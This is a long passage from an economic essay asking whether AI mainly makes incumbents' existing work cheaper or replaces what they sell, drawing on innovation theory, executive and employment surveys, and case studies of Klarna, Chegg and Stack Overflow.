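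Some changes are difficult even when a company has all the technology. Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, distinguish knowledge of a product's components from knowledge of how they fit together, and use a maker of large ceiling fans to illustrate the difference. A better blade or a stronger motor is an incremental innovation. Central air conditioning is a radical one, because it needs new components and a new design. A portable fan uses much the same blade, motor and controls as the ceiling fan, but they interact differently, and this is an architectural innovation. (The remaining type, modular innovation, replaces a component and leaves the design alone, as when a digital dialling device replaces an analog one in a telephone.)

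Architectural innovations can look minor but badly hurt established companies. In the mid-1970s, Xerox faced competitors with smaller, more reliable copiers that required little new science. Xerox had invented the core technology, but it took almost eight years to bring out a competitive model and lost half its market share in that time. Engineers at the radio maker RCA built a prototype portable transistor radio in the 1950s, but the company saw little reason to pursue it. Sony then entered the American market with small transistor radios, and for many years it made them with technology licensed from RCA.

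Henderson and Clark argue that once an industry has settled on a standard design, a company stops thinking about how the product's parts fit together. Its knowledge of how they fit becomes built into who talks to whom and which problems people look for. This works well until the design changes, and then people don't notice that they are still relying on the old knowledge.

They were writing about manufactured products, but the idea also helps explain what happened in factories. The mill at Taftville had electric motors but kept a layout designed for steam. A law firm might likewise give every lawyer an AI model and keep the same sequence of drafts, reviews and approvals. It would be paying for AI, but its costs might hardly fall. In the service-firm example, adoption takes one step and cuts the cost from 80 to 60. A real law firm could buy the same AI as its competitors, still have costs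 close to 80, and so lose money at the new price of 75. Its clients would still want legal work but would get it from another firm.

### Products that start out worse

New technologies are often worse than old ones at first, which makes it hard to know when to switch. In 1986 Richard Foster described technologies as following S-shaped curves, in which performance improves slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as the technology approaches its limits. Steamships, for example, started out worse than sailing ships and later overtook them. A company that waits until the new technology is clearly better will face competitors that have years of experience with it. But real technologies often improve in bursts, so it is much easier to see in hindsight when one overtook another than to predict it.

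Clayton Christensen added that a new product can take over a market without ever becoming better than the old one. *Disruptive Innovation* (Christensen, McDonald and colleagues, 2018) traces the theory to his study of computer disk drives. Established companies usually led when a new drive improved on something customers already valued, such as capacity. Newcomers usually led when the drive was worse by those measures but smaller, lighter or more rugged, and the established companies often failed.

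In Christensen's theory, products often improve faster than customers' needs grow, so the leading companies end up selling more performance than many people want. This leaves room for a disruptive product, which is worse by the usual measures but cheaper or more convenient. Incumbents have little reason to invest in it, because it would earn lower margins and their best customers can't use it. Most innovations instead improve products for existing customers, and Christensen calls these "sustaining".

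Disruptive products can enter at the bottom of an existing market or create a new one. Small steel mills with electric furnaces entered at the bottom, with low-quality reinforcing bars. The large steelmakers were happy to give up that business because its margins were low, and the small mills later moved into structural beams and sheet steel. Portable transistor radios created a new market, since many of their buyers would otherwise have had no radio of their own.

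Disruption in this sense differs from a pivotal change. The small mills' customers were still buying steel, but the cheapest way to make it had changed, and the large steelmakers had expensive plants built for another method. They would have found the new technology much harder to adopt than the service firm did, even though the product was the same.

Christensen and colleagues also came to describe disruption as relative to a company's business model. The internet helped catalogue retailers make more money from their existing business, because they already took orders at a distance and shipped goods. The same technology was disruptive to retailers with physical stores that could not use it to lower their costs. People often ignore this qualification and call any serious threat disruptive. Between 1993 and 2016, the terms "disruptive technology" and "disruptive innovation" appeared in 66,773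 general-interest articles but only 133 academic articles on management.

Applications of the theory to AI can have the same problem. In *Why AI is different and what disruptive innovation theory predicts*, Ojomo (2025) compares AI models to transistors and small steel mills. He expects them to move from narrow, assistive tasks into companies' core work and "displace incumbent approaches." He may well be right, but an accounting firm can change its approach and keep its clients, so AI could displace the approach without displacing the firm. The Christensen Institute, where Ojomo works, makes this distinction elsewhere, noting that a new technology is rarely disruptive in itself and that companies can use the same one to improve what they already sell.

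The distinction also affects how a company should organise its response. Christensen's research suggests giving a separate unit the freedom to develop the disruptive product, because the main business will tend to deny it resources. Gans (2016), in *The Other Disruption*, warns that bringing the new technology back into the main operations is harder than it sounds. The purpose of productivity automation is to change those main operations. For example, a separate AI laboratory, even a successful one, won't reduce the cost of a tax return until the people who prepare tax returns work differently.

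### Four threats to an incumbent

Adner and Lieberman sort the threats to an incumbent's profits and market share into four kinds. Internal dysfunction covers poor decisions, office politics and inertia. Rivalry comes from established competitors that cut their costs or improve their products. Substitutes meet the same need with a different technology. Complements first make the incumbent's product more valuable, then take away the incumbent's customers or profit.

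They count only substitutes and complements as disruption, because those threats come from companies that did not start out as direct competitors. By that definition, a service firm whose competitors all adopt AI faces ordinary rivalry. If it fails to respond because its departments can't agree on how to use AI, it also has internal dysfunction. A firm whose clients use AI to do the work themselves has lost them to a substitute, or to a complement if AI had been helping the firm serve them.

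AI that a firm buys to do its work is a complement, and Adner and Lieberman describe three ways complements can do harm.

| Threat | Demand for the incumbent's product | What the incumbent loses | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A substitute becomes good enough | Falls | Sales, though it may keep its market share | Cable-operated diggers, after hydraulic ones |
| A complement makes competitors' products just as good (commoditisation) | Stays the same | Profit margin and bargaining power | Phone makers, after Android |
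| A complement's maker enters the business | Stays the same or grows | Market share | UPS and FedEx, after Amazon began delivering packages |
| A complement replaces the product (value inversion) | Falls | Sales | Headhunters, after LinkedIn |

A company that sells AI could do any of the last three to a service firm. It might help a newcomer with five employees match the quality of a firm with five hundred. It might sell the finished service itself, or its product might become so easy to use that clients no longer need the firm.

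Commoditisation is easy to overlook because customers keep buying. Adner and Lieberman's example is restaurant delivery in 2020. Services such as Uber Eats brought restaurants more orders but made their locations and dining rooms less important. Kitchens without dining rooms, in cheaper locations, could then compete for the same orders. People were still buying meals, but the delivery services were keeping more of what customers paid. If commoditisation goes far enough, it removes the profit in selling a product and becomes a pivotal change, as it did for the makers of digital cameras.

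### Why an incumbent gains less from an invention

Cannibalisation gives incumbents a reason to hold back, which economists formalise as the replacement effect. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) compared the value of a cost-saving invention to a monopolist with its value to an inventor who licenses it to a competitive industry. The monopolist gains only the increase over the profit it already earns.

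In an invented example, the number of units customers buy is 120 minus the price. An invention cuts the cost of a unit from 60 to 40. Before the invention, a monopolist makes the most profit by charging 90. It sells 30 units at a profit of 30 each, for a total of 900. Afterwards, it makes the most by charging 80. It then sells 40 units at a profit of 40 each, for a total of 1,600, so the invention is worth 700 to it.

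In a competitive industry the price equals the old cost of 60, and customers buy 60 units. The inventor can charge a royalty of 20 per unit, the whole saving, for a total of 1,200. If the royalty were any higher, the companies would go back to the old method. If the invention cost 1,000 to develop, the inventor would go ahead and the monopolist would not.

In Arrow's analysis, the difference grows with the size of the saving until it equals the monopolist's entire old profit, which is 900 here. The more profitable the existing business, the more it can discourage its owner from making a large improvement.

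This depends on Arrow's strong assumption that only the monopolist could invent anything in its market. He treated a dominant company that newcomers could challenge as closer to the competitive case. The assumption no longer held for Kodak by the mid-1990s, when other companies were entering the digital camera market.

Arrow's result is also about making the same product more cheaply, while Kodak faced a new product. *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that a monopolist can have the stronger incentive to introduce a new product, particularly when it is better than the old one. A company that sells both products can set their prices together, while two separate companies would undercut each other. Arrow's argument is therefore less relevant to Kodak than people tend to assume.

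It also gives most service firms little reason to delay adopting AI. An accounting firm with many competitors has no monopoly profit to protect, and in the example it loses money if it waits. A dominant company with high margins and few challengers has more reason to delay, at least until more challengers arrive.

### When customers can do the work themselves

A technology that makes a service cheaper for a firm to produce can also make it cheaper for customers to produce themselves. If the customers' cost falls far enough, the automation that made the firm more productive also replaces the service it sells.

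Suppose one of the service firm's customers could always have done the work without help, but paid the firm 100 because doing it alone would have taken time worth 200. AI then lowers the cost of doing the work alone to 90 and the firm's price to 75, so the customer still pays the firm. When a better AI model lowers the customer's own cost to 50, the firm has to match that or lose the sale. Even if it kept all 100 units by charging 50, it would lose 1,000 a year, since each unit has a variable cost of 40 and the fixed costs are still 2,000. For the firm to break even at that price, the better model would also have to cut its variable cost to 30 per unit.

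AI improved in both steps, with no dramatic change in the technology between them, but in the second step the customer's own cost fell below the firm's price. A firm that tracked only its own costs would have seen them fall twice and might have thought the second fall was even better news than the first.

Ice went through a similar change. In the nineteenth century, companies cut ice from frozen lakes and shipped it to customers. EDUCAUSE's *The Dynamics of Innovation* describes how they steadily lost business to plants that made ice. After the First World War, households began to replace their ice boxes with electric refrigerators, which kept food cold without ice from either source. The natural ice industry had disappeared by the mid-1940s. An ice-cutting company that built its own plant would have made a good decision but still lost its household customers later, because electricity replaced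 the product they bought instead of making it cheaper to produce, as it had done for cloth in textile mills.

Customers don't all leave at once, because some can replace the seller more easily than others. Someone with a simple tax return and a free evening can do without an accountant sooner than a company with offices in six countries. Some work may also stay with the seller after customers can do most of it themselves. Adner and Lieberman give the example of computer simulations of wind tunnels and crash tests, which first made physical testing more productive and then became accurate enough to replace much of it. Engineers came to use physical tests mainly for certification rather than to improve designs. A service firm might similarly keep the work that clients need someone else to take responsibility for. That could be a good business but too small to cover the firm's existing fixed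 costs.

It makes more sense to classify each service a company sells than to classify the whole company. For example, AI could replace an accounting firm's simple tax return service and make its audits cheaper to produce.

### Signs that separate the two

Revenue is a poor measure of whether a market is disappearing. When every firm in the example adopts AI, revenue falls 25%, from 10,000 to 7,500, because the price is lower, although nobody has stopped buying. The number of units sold, such as returns filed or contracts translated, is a better measure.

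A steady market share can also be misleading. Adner and Lieberman note that incumbents facing a substitute may hold their share of a shrinking market. A company therefore needs to know the market's total sales.

| What to check | Productivity automation | Pivotal change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Units bought from all sellers | Steady or rising | Falling |
| Where lost customers go | To a competitor that sells the same service | To their own staff using AI, to a different product, or nowhere |
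| What happens when the firm matches competitors' prices | Many customers come back | Few come back |
| Profit at the firms that use AI best | Stays positive | Shrinks or disappears |

No single row is conclusive. Purchases also fall in a recession, and a new competitor can ruin a company's profits without any change in technology. Commoditisation appears in the last row, when even the firms with the lowest costs make little money, but not in the first, because customers are still buying. Where lost customers go is probably the most informative sign, and a company can often find out by asking them.

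These signs can also come too late to be much use. Small or new customers may give an earlier warning, because they have the simplest work and the weakest ties to the firm. Total sales can hold up for years while older clients remain, even if people who would once have become clients at 25 now use AI instead. A firm can also give its own staff the AI models that clients can buy, have them do a sample of ordinary jobs using only what a client would know, and compare the cost with what it charges. Repeating this test with each new generation of models would show how quickly that cost and the firm's price are converging, possibly before it loses any customers.

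## Evidence that AI mostly makes existing work cheaper

Between November 2025 and January 2026, nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries answered a survey about AI in their own companies. About seven in ten of the companies used AI, but about nine in ten executives said it had not affected productivity over the past three years, and a similar share saw no effect on employment. These answers would be strange if most of the companies were in Kodak's position. They fit the early years of productivity automation better, when mills had bought electric motors but still drove their looms through the old shafts.

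### What customers still need a company for

A bank may use AI to read loan applications, but its borrowers still need a lender and its depositors still need a safe place to keep their money. Only licensed companies can legally take deposits. Hospital patients need beds, scanners, surgeons and somebody who is legally responsible for their treatment. If a manufacturer used AI to design its next pump, its customers would still have to buy a pump. AI can do some of the work behind these products, but it can't replace them the way phone screens replaced prints.

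Incumbents also have customers, brands, data and distribution. A bank's records of past payments help it judge who will repay a loan, and a competitor doesn't get those records by renting the same AI model. But these advantages help only while people still want the product, as Kodak found. The argument therefore depends mostly on the physical, financial or legal part of what a company sells, and is much weaker for a company that sells only text, advice or code.

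Because competitors can buy the same models, competition should pass most of the savings on to customers, as in the service-firm example. On this view, a bank shouldn't expect AI to make it much more profitable, or expect to disappear if it adopts AI a year late. The claim that customers get most of the savings is mostly theory so far, because the large surveys of executives did not measure how much had reached them.

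### How many companies use AI

Estimates of the share of American companies using AI range from about a tenth to more than three-quarters, even for roughly the same months. The lowest come from the Census Bureau, which asks hundreds of thousands of businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) sets out the results. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest figure in the table, which comes from a survey of executives. The remaining figure comes from a survey of corporate finance chiefs, described in the Richmond Fed's *How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (2026).

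| Who answered | What counted | When | Share of companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US businesses, Census Bureau | Using AI to produce goods or services | September 2023 | 3.7% |
| US businesses, Census Bureau | Using AI to produce goods or services | Late 2025 | About 10% |
| US businesses, Census Bureau | Using AI in any business function | From November 2025 | About 18% |
| US finance chiefs | Investing in AI | 2025 | Nearly 60% |
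| US executives, Atlanta Fed | Using any AI technology on a list that included robots and self-driving vehicles | November 2025 | 78% |

The Census Bureau's figure rose from 10% to 18% mainly because the bureau changed the question. The Bank of England, which helped run the survey of executives, also notes in its slides that results depend on which companies answer and who in the company replies. A finance chief may not know that marketing staff use a chatbot every day, and may count a trial that nobody uses.

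A company can adopt AI but use it little. The executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and 28% did not use it at all. According to the Richmond Fed, nearly 60% of smaller American companies planned to spend less than $20,000 on AI in 2026, while about 30% of large ones planned to spend more than $1 million. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed a representative sample of American workers and called adoption "widespread but shallow". AI had reached many occupations and tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of the workers used it.

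### What executives report

Yotzov and colleagues, including the economists Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis, worked with three central banks and an Australian university to survey established panels of executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The British and American panels have matched official figures for output and employment well over the past decade, and their members have been good at predicting their own companies' sales and hiring a year ahead. This makes the survey more reliable than most questionnaires about AI.

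| Country | Companies using AI | No effect on productivity so far | Average effect on employment so far | Expected productivity gain over three years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 78% | 91% | −0.09% | 2.3% |
| United Kingdom | 71% | 89% | −0.14% | 1.9% |
| Germany | 65% | 91% | +0.07% | 0.9% |
| Australia | 59% | 79% | +0.32% | 0.9% |

Executives chose from five answers, from a large negative effect to a large positive one. To calculate averages, Yotzov and colleagues counted a small effect as 2.5% and a large one, meaning anything above 5%, as 7.5%. By this method, AI had raised productivity by an average of 0.29% over three years, about the same as if a ninth of the companies had made a small gain and the rest none. The method would understate very large gains, since a company that had doubled its productivity would be counted as gaining only 7.5%.

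The same executives expected larger effects over the next three years, with productivity rising 1.4% on average, output rising 0.8% and employment falling 0.7%. British companies that expected to cut jobs thought about two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people. The expected changes are far smaller than the one in the service-firm example, where AI cut costs by a quarter. The executives also expect to sell slightly more, so few of them can be planning for their customers to leave.

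They could be wrong about that, because forecasting next year's sales from experience is much easier than noticing that a complement is about to replace their product, as phone screens replaced prints. The survey is good evidence of what AI had done to these companies by the end of 2025, but weaker evidence that none of them faces a pivotal change.

Other American data show equally little effect on employment. The Census Bureau has twice asked businesses how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. Between November 2025 and February 2026, 95.7% reported no change, 2.3% an increase and 2.0% a decrease. The answers were almost the same two years earlier, although far fewer businesses used AI then. In Richmond Fed surveys in December 2025, companies that used AI were no more likely than others to report a recent fall in employment or to expect one.

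Executives have been more enthusiastic in front of investors. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis studied 490,000 earnings calls, in which managers discuss their results with financial analysts, and found that managers increasingly mentioned AI when they talked about productivity (Lichtenberg, *Fed study*, 2026). But the bank cautions in *AI and Productivity* (2026) that the effects are not clear in aggregate data. Managers have much more reason to make AI sound profitable when talking to shareholders than when answering a central bank's survey.

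Some studies do find larger gains. The consultancy PwC reported in June 2026 that productivity grew significantly faster at the companies most exposed to AI (Mousicos, 2026, *Companies Most Exposed to AI Outpacing Others, Says Report*). But being exposed to AI isn't the same as using it, and PwC sells advice on adopting AI, so it benefits if clients believe this. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026) used data on European countries from 2021 to 2025 and found that AI adoption was associated with higher labour productivity, most clearly for image recognition and process automation. The study was done for an association of chambers of commerce that wants more companies to adopt AI, though readers can check its method. It can't easily show whether AI adoption raises productivity or higher productivity leads to AI adoption. Yotzov and colleagues found that companies that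 were already more productive were more likely to use AI, as were companies whose productivity grew faster in 2025.

### Why faster tasks may not appear in the accounts

In controlled experiments, AI often saves people a lot of time on writing, programming or answering customers. A reasonable question is how people have used the time they saved.

Much of the work that AI speeds up was already a small part of the working week. If a person uses AI for 1.5 hours in a 40-hour week on tasks that would otherwise have taken three hours, AI has doubled their speed on those tasks but saved less than 4% of the week. The company still pays the same salary, so it benefits financially only if it employs fewer people or gives them more valuable work.

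The best evidence on what people do with the time AI saves them comes from Denmark. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations where chatbots should matter most, including accountants, lawyers, software developers and customer support staff. They linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours, then compared adopters with similar non-adopters before and after chatbots arrived.

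They found no effect on pay or hours two years after ChatGPT's launch, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects above 2%. The same was true of daily chatbot users and people who reported saving a lot of time. Employment and total wages changed no differently at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at those that did not. Of the chatbot users, 85% said they had used the time they saved for other tasks.

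Some of those tasks existed only because of AI. In workplaces that supported chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on entirely new work. RFBerlin's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, a plain-language summary of the study, reports that about 35% of the new tasks involved reviewing what AI had produced or checking that it complied with the rules, and that teachers had started looking for homework written by chatbots. A school pays for that work and gets no extra teaching from it. But the Danish records cover pay and hours, and the companies' financial data ended in 2022, so some employers could have become more profitable or produced better work without the study detecting it.

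Even a large saving on one task may do little for the whole product. For example, if a bank spends ten hours of staff time on a business loan, two of them drafting documents, and AI halves the drafting time, the loan still takes nine hours. If the file then waits a week for a committee to approve it, the customer gets the money at about the same time as before.

Falling prices can also hide a productivity gain. Suppose that all of the service firm's costs are wages. When AI cuts the cost of a unit from 80 to 60, each worker produces a third more. But if competition also reduces the price from 100 to 75, revenue per worker stays the same. Yotzov and colleagues asked about the volume of sales per employee, which should exclude price changes, but an executive who judged by revenue would report no effect. Some of the missing productivity gain could therefore have gone to customers as lower prices.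 Prices would have to fall a lot for this to explain much, and the companies' small spending on AI makes that unlikely so far.

### The early dip in manufacturing

AI can also make a company less productive for a time. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses data on American manufacturers collected with the Census Bureau for 2017 and 2021, before ChatGPT's release. The AI it covers predicts and recognises things, such as a camera system that learns to spot defective products. In a related survey of about 28,500 plants, 22.8% used AI in 2021 (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*).

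McElheran and colleagues found that plants that used more AI were at first less productive. A one-standard-deviation increase on their index of AI use was associated with 1.33% less output from the same labour, equipment and other inputs. Another method, meant to separate the effect of AI from other differences between plants, gave a loss of about 44%. That estimate applies to plants on the margin of adopting AI, and the researchers do not treat it as typical of companies that were ready for it.

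The plants held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff, which suggests that they were rebuilding how they worked. McElheran said in MIT Sloan's *The 'productivity paradox' of AI adoption in manufacturing firms* that "AI isn't plug-and-play." Older plants lost the most. They often gave up management practices that had served them well, which accounts for about half of their loss.

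Early adopters later grew faster on average. Among younger plants, the same one-step increase in AI use was associated with about 2% more growth in labour productivity between 2017 and 2021. Among companies of all ages, it was associated with 0.8% employment growth over four years in which manufacturing employment fell by 1.5%. These results cover only businesses that survived, so they exclude any that failed partly because of AI.

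The pattern resembles the slow start of electrification, and it means that automation meant to raise productivity can hurt incumbents even when nobody stops buying their products. An office that subscribes to a chatbot doesn't need robots or extra inventory, so its early losses should be smaller. But it can still damage a process that worked, especially if it removes experienced people before anyone there understands what they did.

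### When a company automates too quickly

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets online shoppers pay in instalments, announced in February 2024 that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had handled two-thirds of customer service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that Klarna had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. The company began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human.

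Klarna kept its AI assistant, although people often tell the story as though it had given up on AI. In November 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. Those are Klarna's own figures, and the company had an interest in looking efficient. But they suggest that it had automated too much of one service, then corrected the mistake while automating more of the rest. Throughout, customers came to Klarna to pay in instalments. A company that believed AI threatened its survival might have found it harder to admit the error and slow down.

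Other companies may be taking a similar risk. In Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), Mark Ma reports that managers' optimism about AI has no measurable link to productivity, even though some companies are already cutting jobs. If a company dismisses people because it expects AI to do their work, and AI can't yet do it, the savings on wages will appear in its accounts before the loss of customers does.

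### How fast organisations can change

The AI researchers Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the delay is normal. They expect AI to transform society, but at a speed limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast models improve. They contrast this with technological determinism, the view that superintelligent AI would simply overcome such obstacles, which they attribute to many chief executives of AI companies. They published the piece in November 2026 to launch a research organisation that will study these obstacles, and it states their starting assumptions without testing them.

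Narayanan and Kapoor gave some of the reasons in an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. One of their examples is a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed about two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. A hospital that knows this history will test a new model on its own patients before relying on it, however well the model scores elsewhere. Better models may shorten the testing, but someone still has to do it and take responsibility for the result.

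This is a good argument about hospitals and banks, where mistakes have serious consequences and regulators are involved. It is less reassuring for a company whose customers can switch on their own, because slow organisations delay productivity automation but do little to delay the loss of customers. For example, a student who wants homework help can use a chatbot instead of Chegg, an online study service, without waiting for an organisation to approve it.

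New companies also have less to reorganise. If old routines prevent an incumbent from using AI well, a newcomer without those routines avoids the problem. The manufacturing results, in which younger businesses suffered less and grew more, are consistent with this. Kapoor and colleagues could be right about the pace for society as a whole even if some incumbents fall behind much faster competitors.

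### Old data and improving models

By December 2026, all of these surveys described companies that had used older models. The Danish pay records end in December 2024 and the manufacturing surveys in 2021. The main survey of executives is more recent, but Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026), some of whom worked on it, wrote in *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI* in July 2026 that its data were already about six months old and that they planned an update very soon.

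The survey's British respondents answered in early 2025 and again around the end of the year, and their answers had already changed by the second round.

| UK executives' answers | February–April 2025 | November 2025–January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company uses AI | 61% | 71% |
| Executive does not use AI at work | 45% | 25% |
| Expected productivity gain over three years | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Expected change in employment over three years | −0.8% | −1.4% |

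The expected loss of jobs nearly doubled in less than a year, and models kept improving. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a review by Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), cites evidence that new models can complete increasingly long software tasks, and an estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient each year. An accounting firm therefore can't learn much about AI agents that can prepare a whole set of accounts from a study of people who used a chatbot to draft emails in 2024.

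But faster models had not produced a visible jump in national productivity by the middle of 2026. Carollo and colleagues, who finished most of their analysis in June, judged the effects on aggregate productivity to be small. American productivity growth had picked up, but mostly for reasons that came before generative AI. Carollo and colleagues also think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity. Both judgements seem right, so a company shouldn't treat the small effects of 2025 as a forecast for 2028.

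### What averages hide

The average effect of AI can be nearly zero even if it has changed a few companies a great deal, as long as many others have hardly been affected. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found substantial differences of this kind in a survey of nearly 750 corporate executives. Company surveys also leave out some of the most exposed sellers, such as freelancers. Yotzov and colleagues cite research that found ChatGPT had reduced demand for freelance writing and translation by 20 to 50%.

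*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), published by Denmark's central bank, provides the clearest evidence of a hidden effect. The study followed monthly payrolls until late 2025 at companies that first used AI in 2023. It estimated each company's employment trend before 2023, then measured how far employment had moved from that trend compared with similar companies that did not use AI.

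Employment at the adopters was 6% below trend after two years and about 11% below by late 2025. All of the gap came from companies with the equivalent of fewer than 100 full-time staff, where employment was about 15% below trend. They had hired fewer people rather than dismissing staff. Across all adopters, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 25% below trend, compared with 7% in other occupations. The gap was too small to see in national employment because the shrinking companies employ too few people.

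These findings are hard to reconcile with those of Humlum and Vestergaard, who found no effect on employment at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. The central bank had nearly another year of data, during which the gap grew quickly. It also looked at small companies separately and defined adoption differently. Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the whole gap, since a company might adopt AI and hire less as part of the same plan. Even so, the newer study is a good reason not to assume the earlier result still holds.

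Productivity automation should reduce a company's staff, at least if the company does not expand, but a company that loses customers also cuts staff. The sharper fall in exposed occupations points towards automation, because a company with fewer customers would probably need fewer people of every kind. The evidence across whole industries is less clear. Employment fell more in industries that are more exposed to AI, but Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of this pattern to AI adoption and the rest to these industries having more companies that were shrinking anyway. Those companies' customers may have begun to use AI themselves, or the industries may have been in trouble for other reasons, and payroll records can't show which.

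### Cheaper competitors

The Danish figures give a rough idea of how badly a cheaper competitor could hurt a slow adopter. If a small Danish adopter sold as much as before with 15% fewer staff, and wages were half of its costs, its total costs would fall by about 7.5%, not counting the cost of the AI. A competitor that cut its prices by that much would leave a slow adopter with a 5% margin making losses.

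It is doubtful that this is happening yet. Bonin and colleagues measured employment, not output, so the smaller companies may also be selling less. About half of the Danish companies that used AI said it had not yet been profitable, so they are unlikely to start a price war. Competition of this kind would also take time to show up in surveys of executives, because the company hurt most by a competitor's AI might truthfully answer that AI has not affected its own productivity.

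## Evidence that AI replaces what some companies sell

Some companies are losing customers to AI itself as well as to competitors that use it. Most of them sell answers, text, code or routine expert work, which a general AI model can supply directly. A student who used to pay for help with a chemistry problem can ask a chatbot, and a programmer can ask one to fix a bug. These companies have little else to keep their customers, unlike banks and hospitals.

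The argument that this is a pivotal change depends on two features of the models. First, they are general, so a company that makes one can take over a market without trying to enter it. OpenAI did not need a plan for homework help, just as Apple did not need one for photo prints. Second, customers can use the same models as the seller, so a seller that adopts AI can charge only for what it adds to the model.

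### The carriage makers

In *Blind to Disruption*, the entrepreneur Steve Blank compares companies facing AI with American carriage makers. He counts more than 4,000 carriage makers in the early twentieth century, of which only Studebaker became a car company. Studebaker had made wagons since 1852. It began making electric cars in 1902 and gasoline cars in 1904, at first with engines and chassis from another firm, and made cars until 1966.

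The other 3,999 carriage makers had time to prepare, because early cars were expensive and unreliable and Ford did not introduce the Model T until 1908. Blank thinks most of them were too proud of their craft and too tied to current sales to act. He tells chief executives that they are deciding whether their company will be Studebaker or one of the others.

But Blank also lists causes that a change of attitude would not have removed. Carriage makers worked mainly in wood and leather, while cars needed steel, engines and electrical systems, and most of the smaller firms couldn't raise the money to retool. If only one company in 4,000 made the change, it was probably very hard. It was also risky, because most of the early car companies, Blank notes, did not last as long as Studebaker.

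Money and skills moved into the car industry more easily than companies did. William Durant used the fortune he made in carriages to build General Motors, but his carriage company never made a car. The Fisher brothers left a carriage firm and started a car-body business, which General Motors later bought.

One of Blank's readers asked, "In this AI example, what is the carriage?" Carriage makers all sold much the same product, and the car replaced it. Blank's list of threatened industries includes software, media, logistics, defence and education, which sell very different things. A logistics company, for example, still has to move parcels. The comparison works only for companies whose customers can get what they want from AI instead.

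### Chegg

Chegg fits the comparison well. It sells students subscriptions to study help, mainly worked answers to homework questions. EconoTimes' *Chegg Projects Fourth-Quarter Revenue of $38 Million to $40 Million* (2026) gives its latest results.

| Third-quarter revenue, $ million | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Academic Services | 60.2 | 30.0 | −50% |
| Skilling (job skills and languages) | 17.6 | 16.4 | −6% |
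| Total | 77.7 | 46.5 | −40% |

The 2025 revenue total was already 43% lower than the year before, according to StockStory's *CHGG Q3 Deep Dive* (2025). Chegg therefore lost about two-thirds of its revenue in two years. In October 2025 it announced it would cut 388 jobs, about 45% of its staff.

In April 2023, a month after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, Chegg announced a study assistant built on it. But students kept leaving, presumably because they could use OpenAI's models without paying Chegg.

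Chegg says that free and paid AI services reduced subscriptions and visits to its site. Dan Rosensweig, its chief executive, said AI had "hit our business hard." In 2025 the company also reported that it earned much less from advertising as visits fell.

Chegg probably lost some of those visits before students had compared it with anything. Many people find sites like Chegg by typing a question into Google, which now often shows an AI summary above the links. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 1,065 Chrome users, in which these summaries cut clicks to other websites by 39.8%. Google search had been a complement to Chegg, and then Google began answering the questions itself. A better study assistant would not have solved this problem, because fewer students would have reached it.

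Chegg's cuts may also have reduced its sales in 2026, since a company that lays off nearly half its staff can do less to attract customers. But its quarterly revenue had already fallen 43% when it announced the cuts.

Investors expected the decline long before most of it happened. In May 2023 Chegg's shares lost almost half their value in a day, after Rosensweig said ChatGPT was slowing the growth in new customers. The worst falls in revenue came two years later. By November 2025 the company was worth $96 million, less than four months of revenue at that quarter's rate. In August 2026, StockStory's *Chegg (NYSE:CHGG) Surprises With Q2 CY2026 Sales But Stock Drops* (2026) reported that quarterly revenue had halved in a year but had still beaten analysts' estimates by 5%.

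Chegg could cut costs nearly as fast as it lost revenue because, unlike Kodak, it had no film plants to keep busy. Its loss for the third quarter of 2026 was $4.7 million, down from $17.5 million a year earlier. It may survive as a small company that teaches job skills and languages.

Its language business also shows that AI does not threaten everything in education equally. Shares of Duolingo, the best-known language app, rose nearly 28% in November 2026 after its user growth sped up and it raised its sales forecast, even though general models can translate and hold a conversation (International Business Times, *Duolingo Stock Skyrockets as Accelerating User Growth and Raised Revenue Forecast Revive*, 2026). A plausible reason is that people use Duolingo for daily practice, which a chatbot's answer does not replace, while a student with homework due tomorrow may want only the answer.

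### Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow is a free website where programmers answer each other's questions. They posted 207,204 new questions in March 2014, the most in any month, and 1,442 in July 2026. The table shows yearly question counts from PPC Land and Stack Overflow's revenue from The Citizen's *How AI decimated this Prosus company*.

| Year | New questions | Revenue in the year to the following March, $ million |
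| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 | 94 |
| 2023 | 788,512 | 98 |
| 2024 | 398,648 | 115 |

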